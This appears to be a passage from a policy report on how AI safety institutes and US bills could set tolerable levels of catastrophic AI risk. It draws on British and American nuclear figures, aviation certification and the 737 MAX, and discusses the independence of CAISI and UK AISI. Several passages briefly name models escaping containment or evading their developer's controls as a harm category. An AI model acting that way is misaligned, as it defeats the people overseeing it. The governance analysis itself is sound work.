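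NIST drafts standards for others to adopt through its "Zero Drafts" project. It collects views on a topic, writes a preliminary standard, revises it after public comment, and submits it to a standards organisation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) describes the first draft, which covers the documentation developers publish about their systems. NIST could use the same procedure for a capability threshold without new legal power. The obstacle is more likely political. The administration wants voluntary standards that help industry, and a threshold that led companies to delay their models would be hard to present as helping industry.

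No institute appears to have published a tolerance level of its own.

### The acceptance criteria in the EU Code

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the safety chapter in the European Union's Code of Practice. They spent nine months on it, with several rounds of comment from developers, civil society and other experts. Although the AI Office can enforce the law, the final version, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, sets no common limit on risk, and developers that sign the Code write their own.

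Each signatory must describe and justify its "systemic risk acceptance criteria". These include a series of risk tiers, and the signatory must outline the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. Before putting a model on the market, the signatory identifies and analyses the risks and determines whether they are acceptable under its criteria. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.

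The criteria must be more precise than most of the wording in the companies' earlier frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the measure as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds" for each risk a developer identifies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that the tiers must be based on a model's capabilities. The tiers are therefore capability thresholds in practice, and a developer can comply without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

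Developers may choose the level of risk they accept, but they must choose it in advance. CSET considers this timing critical because developers then cannot adjust the level when a model they want to sell turns out to be dangerous. This does constrain developers, but only partly, because a signatory can update its framework if it records what it changed and why. A company that expected its next model to cross a tier could raise the tier months earlier and give a plausible reason, and the AI Office would then have to decide whether to challenge the change.

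The approach also allows large differences between companies. One signatory might accept a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and another only 1 in 100,000, and both could justify their choices. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* notes that such differences have let developers experiment but make the overall risk hard to understand. However, signatories must notify the AI Office of their frameworks, so the Office can compare all the criteria and the reasons for them. It could publish the range, ask the most permissive companies to explain themselves, and eventually draft a common minimum, for which it has better material than any other institute.

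The EU's compute threshold shows why a common number would need regular revision. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who led the drafting warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations might soon cover far more than the most advanced models. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. The Commission can raise the threshold, and the experts urged it to do so or to use one of its other tools.

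### The British figures for nuclear risk

The strongest precedent for a government body drafting a tolerable level of risk comes from British nuclear power. In the early 1980s the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned electricity company, wanted to build the country's first pressurised water reactor at Sizewell. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning barrister, led a public inquiry that sat for 340 days between 1983 and 1985. In his 1987 report, he recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should have to tolerate from nuclear power stations. He argued that public opinion should underlie these judgements, but that people had too little information to understand how regulators made them. He thought Parliament should take final responsibility.

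Britain's Health and Safety Executive was already the nuclear regulator. Its inspectors licensed sites and could stop a reactor from operating. The commission that oversaw it included members nominated by employers, trade unions and local authorities, so the workers who would bear the risk had some say in its policy.

In 1988 the HSE published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* and invited comments. The document defined tolerating a risk as living with it for the sake of certain benefits, without regarding it as negligible, and in the confidence that someone is controlling it properly. It gave three main figures for an individual's yearly risk of death and compared them with risks that people already faced.

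| Yearly risk of death | What the HSE used it for | Comparable risk at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that workers should ordinarily bear | Work in high-risk groups in industries such as mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | Death in a traffic accident |
| 1 in a million | A risk that is broadly acceptable | Death in a gas fire or explosion at home |

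The HSE had good statistics for every entry in the last column. It based the limits on the risks people already tolerated elsewhere, so it did not need to know how safe reactors were to choose them. It relied on judgement for the rest. The HSE set the limit for the public at a tenth of the limit for workers, and no data could show that the right factor was ten rather than five or 50.

A public inquiry into another proposed reactor, at Hinkley Point in Somerset, examined the document before the HSE published a revised edition in 1992. The new edition kept the three figures and proposed a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for the public near a new nuclear station, ten times stricter than the general limit.

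The HSE required operators to meet the limits and also to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Behrens and Özcan report that numerical thresholds play a smaller part in Britain than in the United States, and that the current nuclear regulator judges each plant on its safety case. The figures mainly set the range of risk within which an operator can argue about cost.

### The American safety goals

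The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed its numerical safety goals after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which a reactor core partly melted. A presidential commission criticised the NRC's approach to safety, and the NRC promised to state its safety philosophy explicitly. Its advisory committee on reactors proposed trial goals in 1980, and the NRC held two workshops in 1981. It published a draft for comment in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years from 1983, and adopted the goals in August 1986.

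The goals compare the risk from a reactor with the other risks its neighbours face. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of death from other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The NRC put the risk of accidental death at about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit for quick deaths is about 1 in 2 million a year. The NRC believed people would regard an added risk of 0.1% as insignificant.

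No one can observe a risk of 1 in 2 million, so the NRC later adopted a goal that analysts could estimate more easily: a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. This goal stands in for the health goals, much as a capability threshold can stand in for a risk threshold. Behrens and Özcan describe it as something operators must demonstrate, while Scholefield and colleagues call it a goal, which is closer to how the NRC uses it. The 1986 policy guides the NRC's rules and is not a pass mark for each plant.

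### What AI lacks

The most obvious thing AI institutes lack is good risk estimates, but the nuclear regulators did not have very good ones either. The main American study of reactor risk appeared in 1975. A review panel found in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The NRC still went on to set its goals. The lack of a reliable estimate is therefore a poor reason for an AI institute to refuse to draft a limit, though it does make it doubtful that anyone could tell whether a model meets that limit. Reactor analysts had failure records for pumps, valves and operators, while AI analysts have little comparable data on the steps of a biological attack.

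A bigger difficulty is that the nuclear figures limit the risk to each individual. Such a limit protects people near a reactor because the danger is concentrated around the plant. An AI catastrophe could strike almost anyone, so each person's share of the risk is tiny even when the total is alarming. If AI exposed each of Britain's nearly 70 million people to the HSE's "broadly acceptable" risk of 1 in a million, about 70 people would die in an average year, so an event that killed 1,000 people every 14 years would meet that standard. The NRC's limit for deaths soon after an accident, applied to all 340 million Americans, would allow an event of that size about every six years. An institute that copied these numbers would set a threshold that is far too lax.

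In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the HSE suggested that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this on an earlier judgement about the oil and chemical plants at Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. To apply the limit to an AI event with 1,000 deaths, a drafter would have to decide how much less likely a larger accident should be. Holding the expected number of deaths constant gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. The Dutch formula, under which an accident ten times as deadly must be 100 times less likely, gives 1 in 2 million. The HSE figure also applies to a single industrial site, so the drafter would have to decide whether the equivalent is a model, a developer or the whole industry.

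The NRC also left sabotage out of its goals because it had no basis for measuring that risk. The same exclusion for AI would leave out most of the dangers that governments have discussed, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. The frequency of attacks depends on people's decisions, and an attacker, unlike a faulty valve, can respond to safeguards. The nuclear precedent is more relevant to accidents in which a model evades human control, but there are no comparable records for those.

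The benefits are also harder to compare. The NRC said that the risk to society from nuclear power should be no greater than the risk from other ways of generating electricity, so it was comparing technologies that provide the same benefit. A frontier model may write software, tutor children and help to design drugs, and no single alternative does all of those things.

Finally, the HSE and the NRC licensed reactors, so operators had to take even their non-binding figures seriously. Both regulators also had a clear reason to write the figures, because Layfield had asked for the British ones and the NRC had promised its goals after Three Mile Island. The ministers at Seoul gave the institutes no such task. A draft from UK AISI would need a minister to request it and a regulator to apply it.

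If a minister did ask, the HSE's procedure would be a better model than its numbers. UK AISI could publish a discussion paper that compares possible limits with mass-casualty risks that Britain already tolerates, such as floods and chemical accidents. The paper would have to show how the limit changes with the unit and the number of deaths. The public, developers and Parliament could respond before anyone adopted a figure.

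Britain took about five years to get from Layfield's report to the 1992 edition, which is far too slow for a capability threshold. But the tolerance level does not have to change with every new model. The HSE's limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million are still in use more than 30 years later, although reactors and the methods for analysing them have changed. A government could adopt an interim limit, spend a year or two consulting on a lasting one, and have its institute revise the capability thresholds every few months as models and evidence change.

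## Certifying: judging whether a model or developer meets the level

An institute that certifies would decide whether a particular model or company meets a given limit. This could give it more power over developers than advising or drafting would, because a company that failed might be unable to sell its product. The British government ruled out the most obvious form of certification when it set up UK AISI, stating that the institute would not designate any AI system as "safe".

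That statement allows narrower findings. UK AISI could report that a model stayed below a specific capability threshold in a specific set of tests, without claiming that the model was safe. But buyers and journalists would probably take any official certificate to mean that the model is safe, and the developer would have little reason to correct them.

### What an institute could certify

Certification can take three forms. An institute could certify individual models, approve the thresholds that developers set for themselves, or license private auditors and leave the judging to them.

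To certify a model, the institute would test it and compare the result with a limit, much as a medicines regulator does before approving a drug. It would also have to decide how confident it must be that the risk is under the limit. The certificate would cover only the version tested, and someone would need to define how large a change to the model requires a new certificate.

To approve a developer's thresholds, the institute would examine the company's safety framework. The EU's AI Office can do something like this with the frameworks that signatories of the Code of Practice send it. Approving thresholds takes less testing but more judgement about values. An institute that approved very different limits for two companies would in effect be accepting the laxer one as good enough for everyone.

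An institute that licensed auditors would decide which firms are competent to judge developers, and would check the firms' work. American bills call these firms independent verification organisations. A small institute could manage this more easily than testing every model. But unless the licence specified a level and a method, two licensed firms could reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one used the median risk and the other the upper bound.

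### The American proposals

Five American proposals would create some form of certification, and one of them, the FRONTIER Act, exists in two versions. None had become law by early December 2026. All five go further than the bills that would only write CAISI's current work into law.

| Proposal | Who sets the level | Who applies it | Who can block a model | Part for the testing centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
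| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Developers, in frameworks that verifiers judge for adequacy | Licensed verifiers | A court, if an attorney general seeks an injunction over a violation | CAISI licenses verifiers and can order extra audits |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Congress, through a benefit test; developers set their own thresholds | Licensed verifiers | Commerce secretary, if the risk is imminent | A new Commerce office does the licensing instead |
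| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal standard | Verifiers | The government | No direct government testing |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Presumably a new Commerce regulator | Verifiers, then the regulator | The regulator, by withholding approval | No direct government testing |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, December) | The government | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary | CAISI can limit how fast capabilities grow |
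| Anthropic's draft (October) | Congress names a harm; Commerce cannot set standards | Evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it | Commerce only registers evaluators |

Under the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan, CAISI would license verifiers. A large developer would have to hire one within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the verifier would check whether the company had complied with the law and whether its safeguards adequately addressed catastrophic risks. The company would have to hand over unredacted documents, although it could impose reasonable security rules. If a model later showed unexpected abilities, the verifier might have to revise a favourable finding. CAISI's director could order another audit after a serious incident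 or a substantial change to a model.

CAISI might have gained some influence over the level itself. CAISI would also write voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. If it then licensed only verifiers who used those guidelines, developers would have to follow them in practice.

Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. But in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that it would do more harm than good as written, because it overrode so many state laws.

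On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft appeared, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's oversight provisions as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill moved the licensing power from CAISI to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the new office would be "unprepared" and "underpowered", with fewer resources than CAISI would have had under the June draft. It points out that the under secretary could raise the compute threshold for coverage but not lower it. Dangerous models could therefore fall outside the law as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train them.

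Only the largest companies would need a verifier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* puts the cut-off at more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A smaller company could have an equally capable model and face only an annual audit of whether it had complied with the rules.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 more on a full written finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, so the government could not have cited an imminent catastrophe and then used an export-control letter, as it did against Fable. The bill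 does not appear to give the secretary emergency power when a verifier finds that safeguards are inadequate but no catastrophe is imminent.

Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version still relies on verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models, but has no binding federal safety standards. It no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the bill.

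Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which the government had to approve an advanced model before release. Private verifiers would test the models. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that a developer would have to wait if the evidence were inconclusive, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let it release the model unless an official stopped it.

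The SAFE AI Act would give the government the largest role. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released the draft text on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, and Beyer says the sponsors are still asking experts for comments.

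This draft would give CAISI the unusual power to require developers to specify limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what they put into developing them, and then to keep to those limits. A limit on growth could slow a company down before any model reached the ability at which a capability threshold would stop it. CAISI could also require a specified amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues believe would let it ban fully automated AI research. The secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, and developers could release several generations of models in that time.

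### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. Politico published it in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the report. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

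To block the model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

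The June withdrawal of Fable shows why a developer might want a court involved, since officials acted on reasons they did not publish and Anthropic disputed. But a court could review an emergency order afterward, as the July FRONTIER Act provides, without having to approve it first. Hashim also considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the language on state laws and suggested later proposals would address some of the other problems.

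### Private verifiers or government testers

Supporters of private verification argue that a market can keep up with AI better than officials can. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he argued that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law. He called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who would be accountable for real-world outcomes. It is not obvious how that accountability would work for catastrophes, because a verifier that passed a model with a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of catastrophe would probably see no disaster for decades and would look as good as a stricter competitor.

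Competition could also reward weak audits. Bullock predicted that under Anthropic's draft, which has no licensing requirement, auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Licensing auditors would help only if the government could recognise a bad audit and was willing to punish the auditor responsible. The July FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on the market for verifiers and their independence from the industry.

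The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether a private market is worth building. There are only about five frontier labs, so a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. The think tank, responding to OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation, also warned that a testing requirement is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace with every release. CAISI is far from that, with enough funding in 2026 for only about 43 people. Assigning all of them to the five labs would put eight or nine in each and leave nobody to write standards.

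Auditors may start work before any of these bills becomes law. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. No statute defines how much risk is too much, so the auditors will presumably have to judge each company by its own thresholds.

In a September letter, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to go further by requiring independent audits and having the government set the standards itself (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The SAFE AI Act clearly meets the demand for government-set standards, but the revised FRONTIER Act does not.

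### Statutory lines that name a harm

The July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft describe catastrophic harm in nearly the same terms, which follow California's AI law, SB 53. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable, material risk" that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping with a weapon, escaping control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime. Anthropic's draft requires a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

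The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Great American AI Act did not require the harm to occur in a single incident. If a model helped 30 people commit separate poisonings that each killed two victims, the 60 deaths could count under that draft but not under the July bill.

These definitions specify the kind and size of harm, but not its probability, the period over which to measure it, or the confidence required. One verifier could read "material" as a yearly chance of 1 in 100, and another as 1 in 10,000. If 20 independent models were in use for ten years, each just below the limit, the chance of at least one such incident would be about 87% on the first reading and 2% on the second. Developers can use the definitions to decide which dangers to look for and report, but a verifier could not use them to pass or fail a model without choosing the missing numbers.

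Anthropic's draft uses its definition for a more demanding purpose, as the condition for blocking a model, so a judge would have to decide how likely the harm must be. The word "imminent" is also a problem, because if attackers needed years to build a weapon, the risk could be large but not imminent when the company released the model. By the time the risk was imminent, withdrawing the model might come too late.

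### The July bill's benefit test

The July FRONTIER Act also contains a rule for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Verifiers would assess whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". According to Trahan's office, this means mitigation "adequate to ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk".

The simplest way to apply this is to compare expected values. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing an event that kills 10,000 people, and the verifier values each life at $13 million, close to the figure the US Department of Transportation uses. The expected loss is 0.01 × 10,000 × $13 million, or $1.3 billion. If the expected benefits are worth $20 billion, the model passes. It would still pass if the chance were 15%, because the break-even point is about 15.4% ($20 billion ÷ $130 billion).

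The results are even stranger for smaller disasters. A thousand deaths would count as a $13 billion loss, so a model certain to kill 1,000 people would pass. The earlier limit of 1 in 10,000 for an event of that size corresponds to an expected loss of only $1.3 million.

The definition does not require a verifier to apply the test this way, and a verifier might object that no sensible person would. Any other method, though, involves choices that the definition leaves open. The table starts from the same model, with a 1% risk of 10,000 deaths, and changes one choice at a time.

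| Verifier's choice | Expected loss | Benefits counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate of the risk, all benefits | $1.3 billion | $20 billion | Passes |
| Upper estimate of the risk (10%) | $13 billion | $20 billion | Passes |
| Only benefits beyond those of existing models | $1.3 billion | $1 billion | Fails |
| Extra weight for large disasters, as in the Dutch nuclear formula | $1.3 trillion | $20 billion | Fails |

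The last row uses an accident with ten deaths as the baseline. Relative to that baseline, the Dutch formula is 1,000 times stricter for an accident with 10,000 deaths than counting expected deaths alone. The definition doesn't specify whether to use this weighting, which benefits to include or what a life is worth, so the verifier would be setting the tolerance level, even though Congress appeared to have set it. Different verifiers could set different levels, and a developer could look for a verifier whose level suited it.

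The test also allows more risk from more profitable models. A model with $20 billion in benefits could pass while an equally dangerous one with $1 billion failed, even though the first would probably have more users and therefore more potential attackers. The developer would also usually supply the forecast of benefits, and it has an obvious reason to be optimistic.

The idea behind the clause is reasonable, since a fixed limit that ignored benefits could keep a model off the market even if it would save far more lives through medical research than it put at risk. Medicines regulators accept serious side effects in a cancer drug that they would reject in a headache pill. But a public regulator makes that decision, and the patient who takes the drug receives the benefit as well as the risk. Many of the people who might die in an AI catastrophe would have gained little from the model and would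 have no say in a private firm's assessment.

British nuclear regulators avoid the worst of these results by weighing costs against benefits only when the risk is below a fixed ceiling. A similar ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year for events that kill at least 1,000 people would rule out the model in the example, however large its benefits, if its 1% risk were yearly. Below the ceiling, verifiers could still weigh benefits when deciding which further safeguards were worth their cost.

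Hashim and colleagues do not report whether the revised FRONTIER Act keeps the clause. If it does, verifiers will still have to make the choices in the table. If the Act drops the clause without a binding standard to replace it, verifiers will have even less guidance on how much risk to accept.

### How aviation fills in the number

Aviation law also relies on a vague phrase. The American rule on aircraft systems requires only that the most serious failures be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour in a separate guidance document.

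Regulators derived that figure from accident records and an assumption. Past experience suggested that serious accidents happened about once per million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of them. To keep new designs from doing worse, regulators allowed one system-related accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this severity, a number they openly called arbitrary, and divided the allowance equally among them.

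Aircraft certification therefore has several steps. The rule states the aim in words, the guidance supplies a number, the manufacturer calculates whether its design meets the number, and the FAA issues a certificate. Most of the AI proposals skip the middle steps and leave the auditor to apply the words directly. The SAFE AI Act would allow the government to set the missing standards. The July FRONTIER Act might have allowed this through the under secretary's minimum requirements for safety frameworks, though Trahan's office describes that rulemaking power as narrow. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as safe.

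An institute would be better suited to writing this kind of guidance than to certifying models. After consulting the public and getting the commerce secretary's approval, CAISI could explain what probability makes a risk "material" and how confident a verifier must be. The secretary would then be responsible for the tolerance level, and every verifier would apply the same one. CAISI would have no accident records like the FAA's, so it would have to rely more on judgement to set the figure.

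### Delegation and the 737 MAX

The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's own employees to approve designs and test results on its behalf, and does not check most of the manufacturer's calculations itself. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees were in this programme, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a false reading from a single sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The limit of one in a billion did not protect the passengers because Boeing never applied it to this fault. Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure instead of a catastrophic one because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. Under FAA guidance, a major failure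 may happen about once in 100,000 flight-hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one.

Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, increasing how far it could move the horizontal tail from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not updated its certification documents promptly to reflect such changes. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

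The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS, and had described the result as catastrophic. Four Boeing employees with delegated authority knew about the test, and none told the FAA. The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

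The inquiries disagreed about delegation in general. A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation should continue, with improvements. The House committee thought the system was fundamentally flawed because an aircraft that officially complied with the rules had crashed twice in less than five months. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical new feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will react.

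Much of what went wrong with the MAX could also happen with independent AI verifiers, even though they would not be the developer's own employees. Boeing's decision that a fault was merely "major" determined which limit applied. Similarly, a developer that judged its model incapable of helping with biological weapons could avoid its strictest threshold before any verifier had calculated a risk. AI developers also change their models much more often than Boeing changes its aircraft, so an assessment could go out of date within weeks.

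A licensing body would therefore need enough expertise to repeat some of the auditors' work. Each year, CAISI could retest a few models that verifiers had already passed, without warning the verifiers, and compare the results. The Great American AI Act would have let CAISI order another audit to validate an earlier finding. That power would be much more useful if CAISI could use its own tests to identify doubtful findings.

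## Independence from ministers, developers and security agencies

CAISI could use retests to catch bad audits only if it were free to report the results. Some results will embarrass a minister, cost a developer money, or reveal something a security agency would rather keep secret. All three have some power over the institutes, because ministers appoint their leaders and set their remits, developers supply the models and many of the staff, and security agencies can classify the work.

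### Ministers and the White House

CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. The Commerce Department first chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, who lasted four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still going through onboarding. The department did not explain why it had changed its mind, but the Washington Post reported that Burns lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

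Fall resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent leader on 8 November, according to ABC News. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary on 13 August to ask why Burns and Fall had left. He cited reports that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men, but he also wrote that Fall had resigned, which matches MeriTalk's account. The evidence of political interference is therefore much stronger for Burns than for Fall.

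Officials also restricted what the centre could make public. In May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and Transformer reports that it gave no explanation. In June officials halted CAISI's model assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising Wall Street Journal reporting, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who ordered the halt.

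The halt was narrower than some accounts suggest. NIST lists three later assessments by the centre, all of Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3), as well as new guidance documents. It lists no assessment devoted to an American model after June, but the last one appears to be a joint test with the British institute from late 2024, so the gap may be older than the June order. The reports on Chinese models also seem to have become less complete. Khanna complained that they no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points.

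In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to a report relayed by Reuters. About six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, the commerce secretary had invited the two men to co-manage the centre. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

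Some critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's work, and that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others think that working near the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The second view has some merit. People with better access to the president made the decision to withdraw Fable, and CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect on it. Kratsios has also told lawmakers that the centre needs more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

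But one of the centre's new supervisors reportedly helped to stop its publications, and the administration had asked for a larger 2027 budget before it planned the move. The centre could gain influence inside the government while outsiders lose the ability to tell whether officials are following its findings. This would be a poor exchange for setting thresholds, because a minister could cite the institute's expertise to justify a decision that its tests did not support.

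### The British remit

UK AISI has no more formal protection than CAISI. Peter Kyle did not have to ask Parliament before he changed its name and narrowed its remit in February 2025. The announcement also created a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle made the announcement three days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit.

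An institute cannot judge how close a model is to a limit on a harm it no longer measures, so a government's choice of which dangers the institute studies affects thresholds. An elected government is entitled to make that choice, and Kyle announced this one openly, but a later minister could just as easily drop biological weapons from the institute's testing.

British ministers do not appear to have blocked any assessments. In July 2026, UK AISI published results that named American models, which CAISI's reports mention mainly as comparisons for Chinese ones. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, so close ties to political leaders need not prevent publication. But UK AISI's independence has been tested less severely than CAISI's, because most of the developers it examines are American, and a bad result for one of them is less awkward for a British minister than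 for an American official.

### Developers

CAISI and UK AISI need developers' help to test closed models properly. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, compared it with American models whose system-level safeguards were off, so that the American models would refuse less and show their full abilities (CAISI, 2026). Outsiders cannot normally get that access. A developer that disliked a published finding could offer less help next time without breaking any law.

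In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated versions of its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The renegotiated versions reflected the administration's priorities, so both the government and the companies wanted changes. The president's June order also makes early government access subject to "nondisclosure requirements". Some confidentiality is reasonable because testers see trade secrets and unfixed flaws, but that leaves open whether a company can also keep the testers' conclusions secret.

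Confidentiality may partly explain why CAISI publishes so much about Chinese models. CAISI needed no agreement with Z.ai to assess GLM-5.2 because the company had released the model's weights on 16 June. It finished the assessment on 8 July and published the key findings on 17 July. Kimi K3's weights were not yet public, and the way the model was hosted meant the two institutes could run only a selection of their cyber tests. But UK AISI also relies on voluntary access and still names American models, so confidentiality is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

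The institutes also recruit from the companies they test. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, where UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also worked. People move the other way too. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the British one, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year, though he said he would give the money to charity.

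Banning moves between developers and the institutes would leave the institutes short of experts. The Institute for Progress points out that companies keep much of their knowledge about frontier models secret, and that the briefings policymakers do get tend to be "high-level and sanitized". Hiring people who have built these models is probably the quickest way to gain that knowledge. A better policy would require new staff to sell their shares, keep them away from their former employer's models for a year or two, and make them wait before joining a developer whose models they tested. Concern about conflicts of interest could have justified limits on Burns's work, but the Commerce Department did not publicly give that as its reason, and Christiano kept his post despite having worked at OpenAI.

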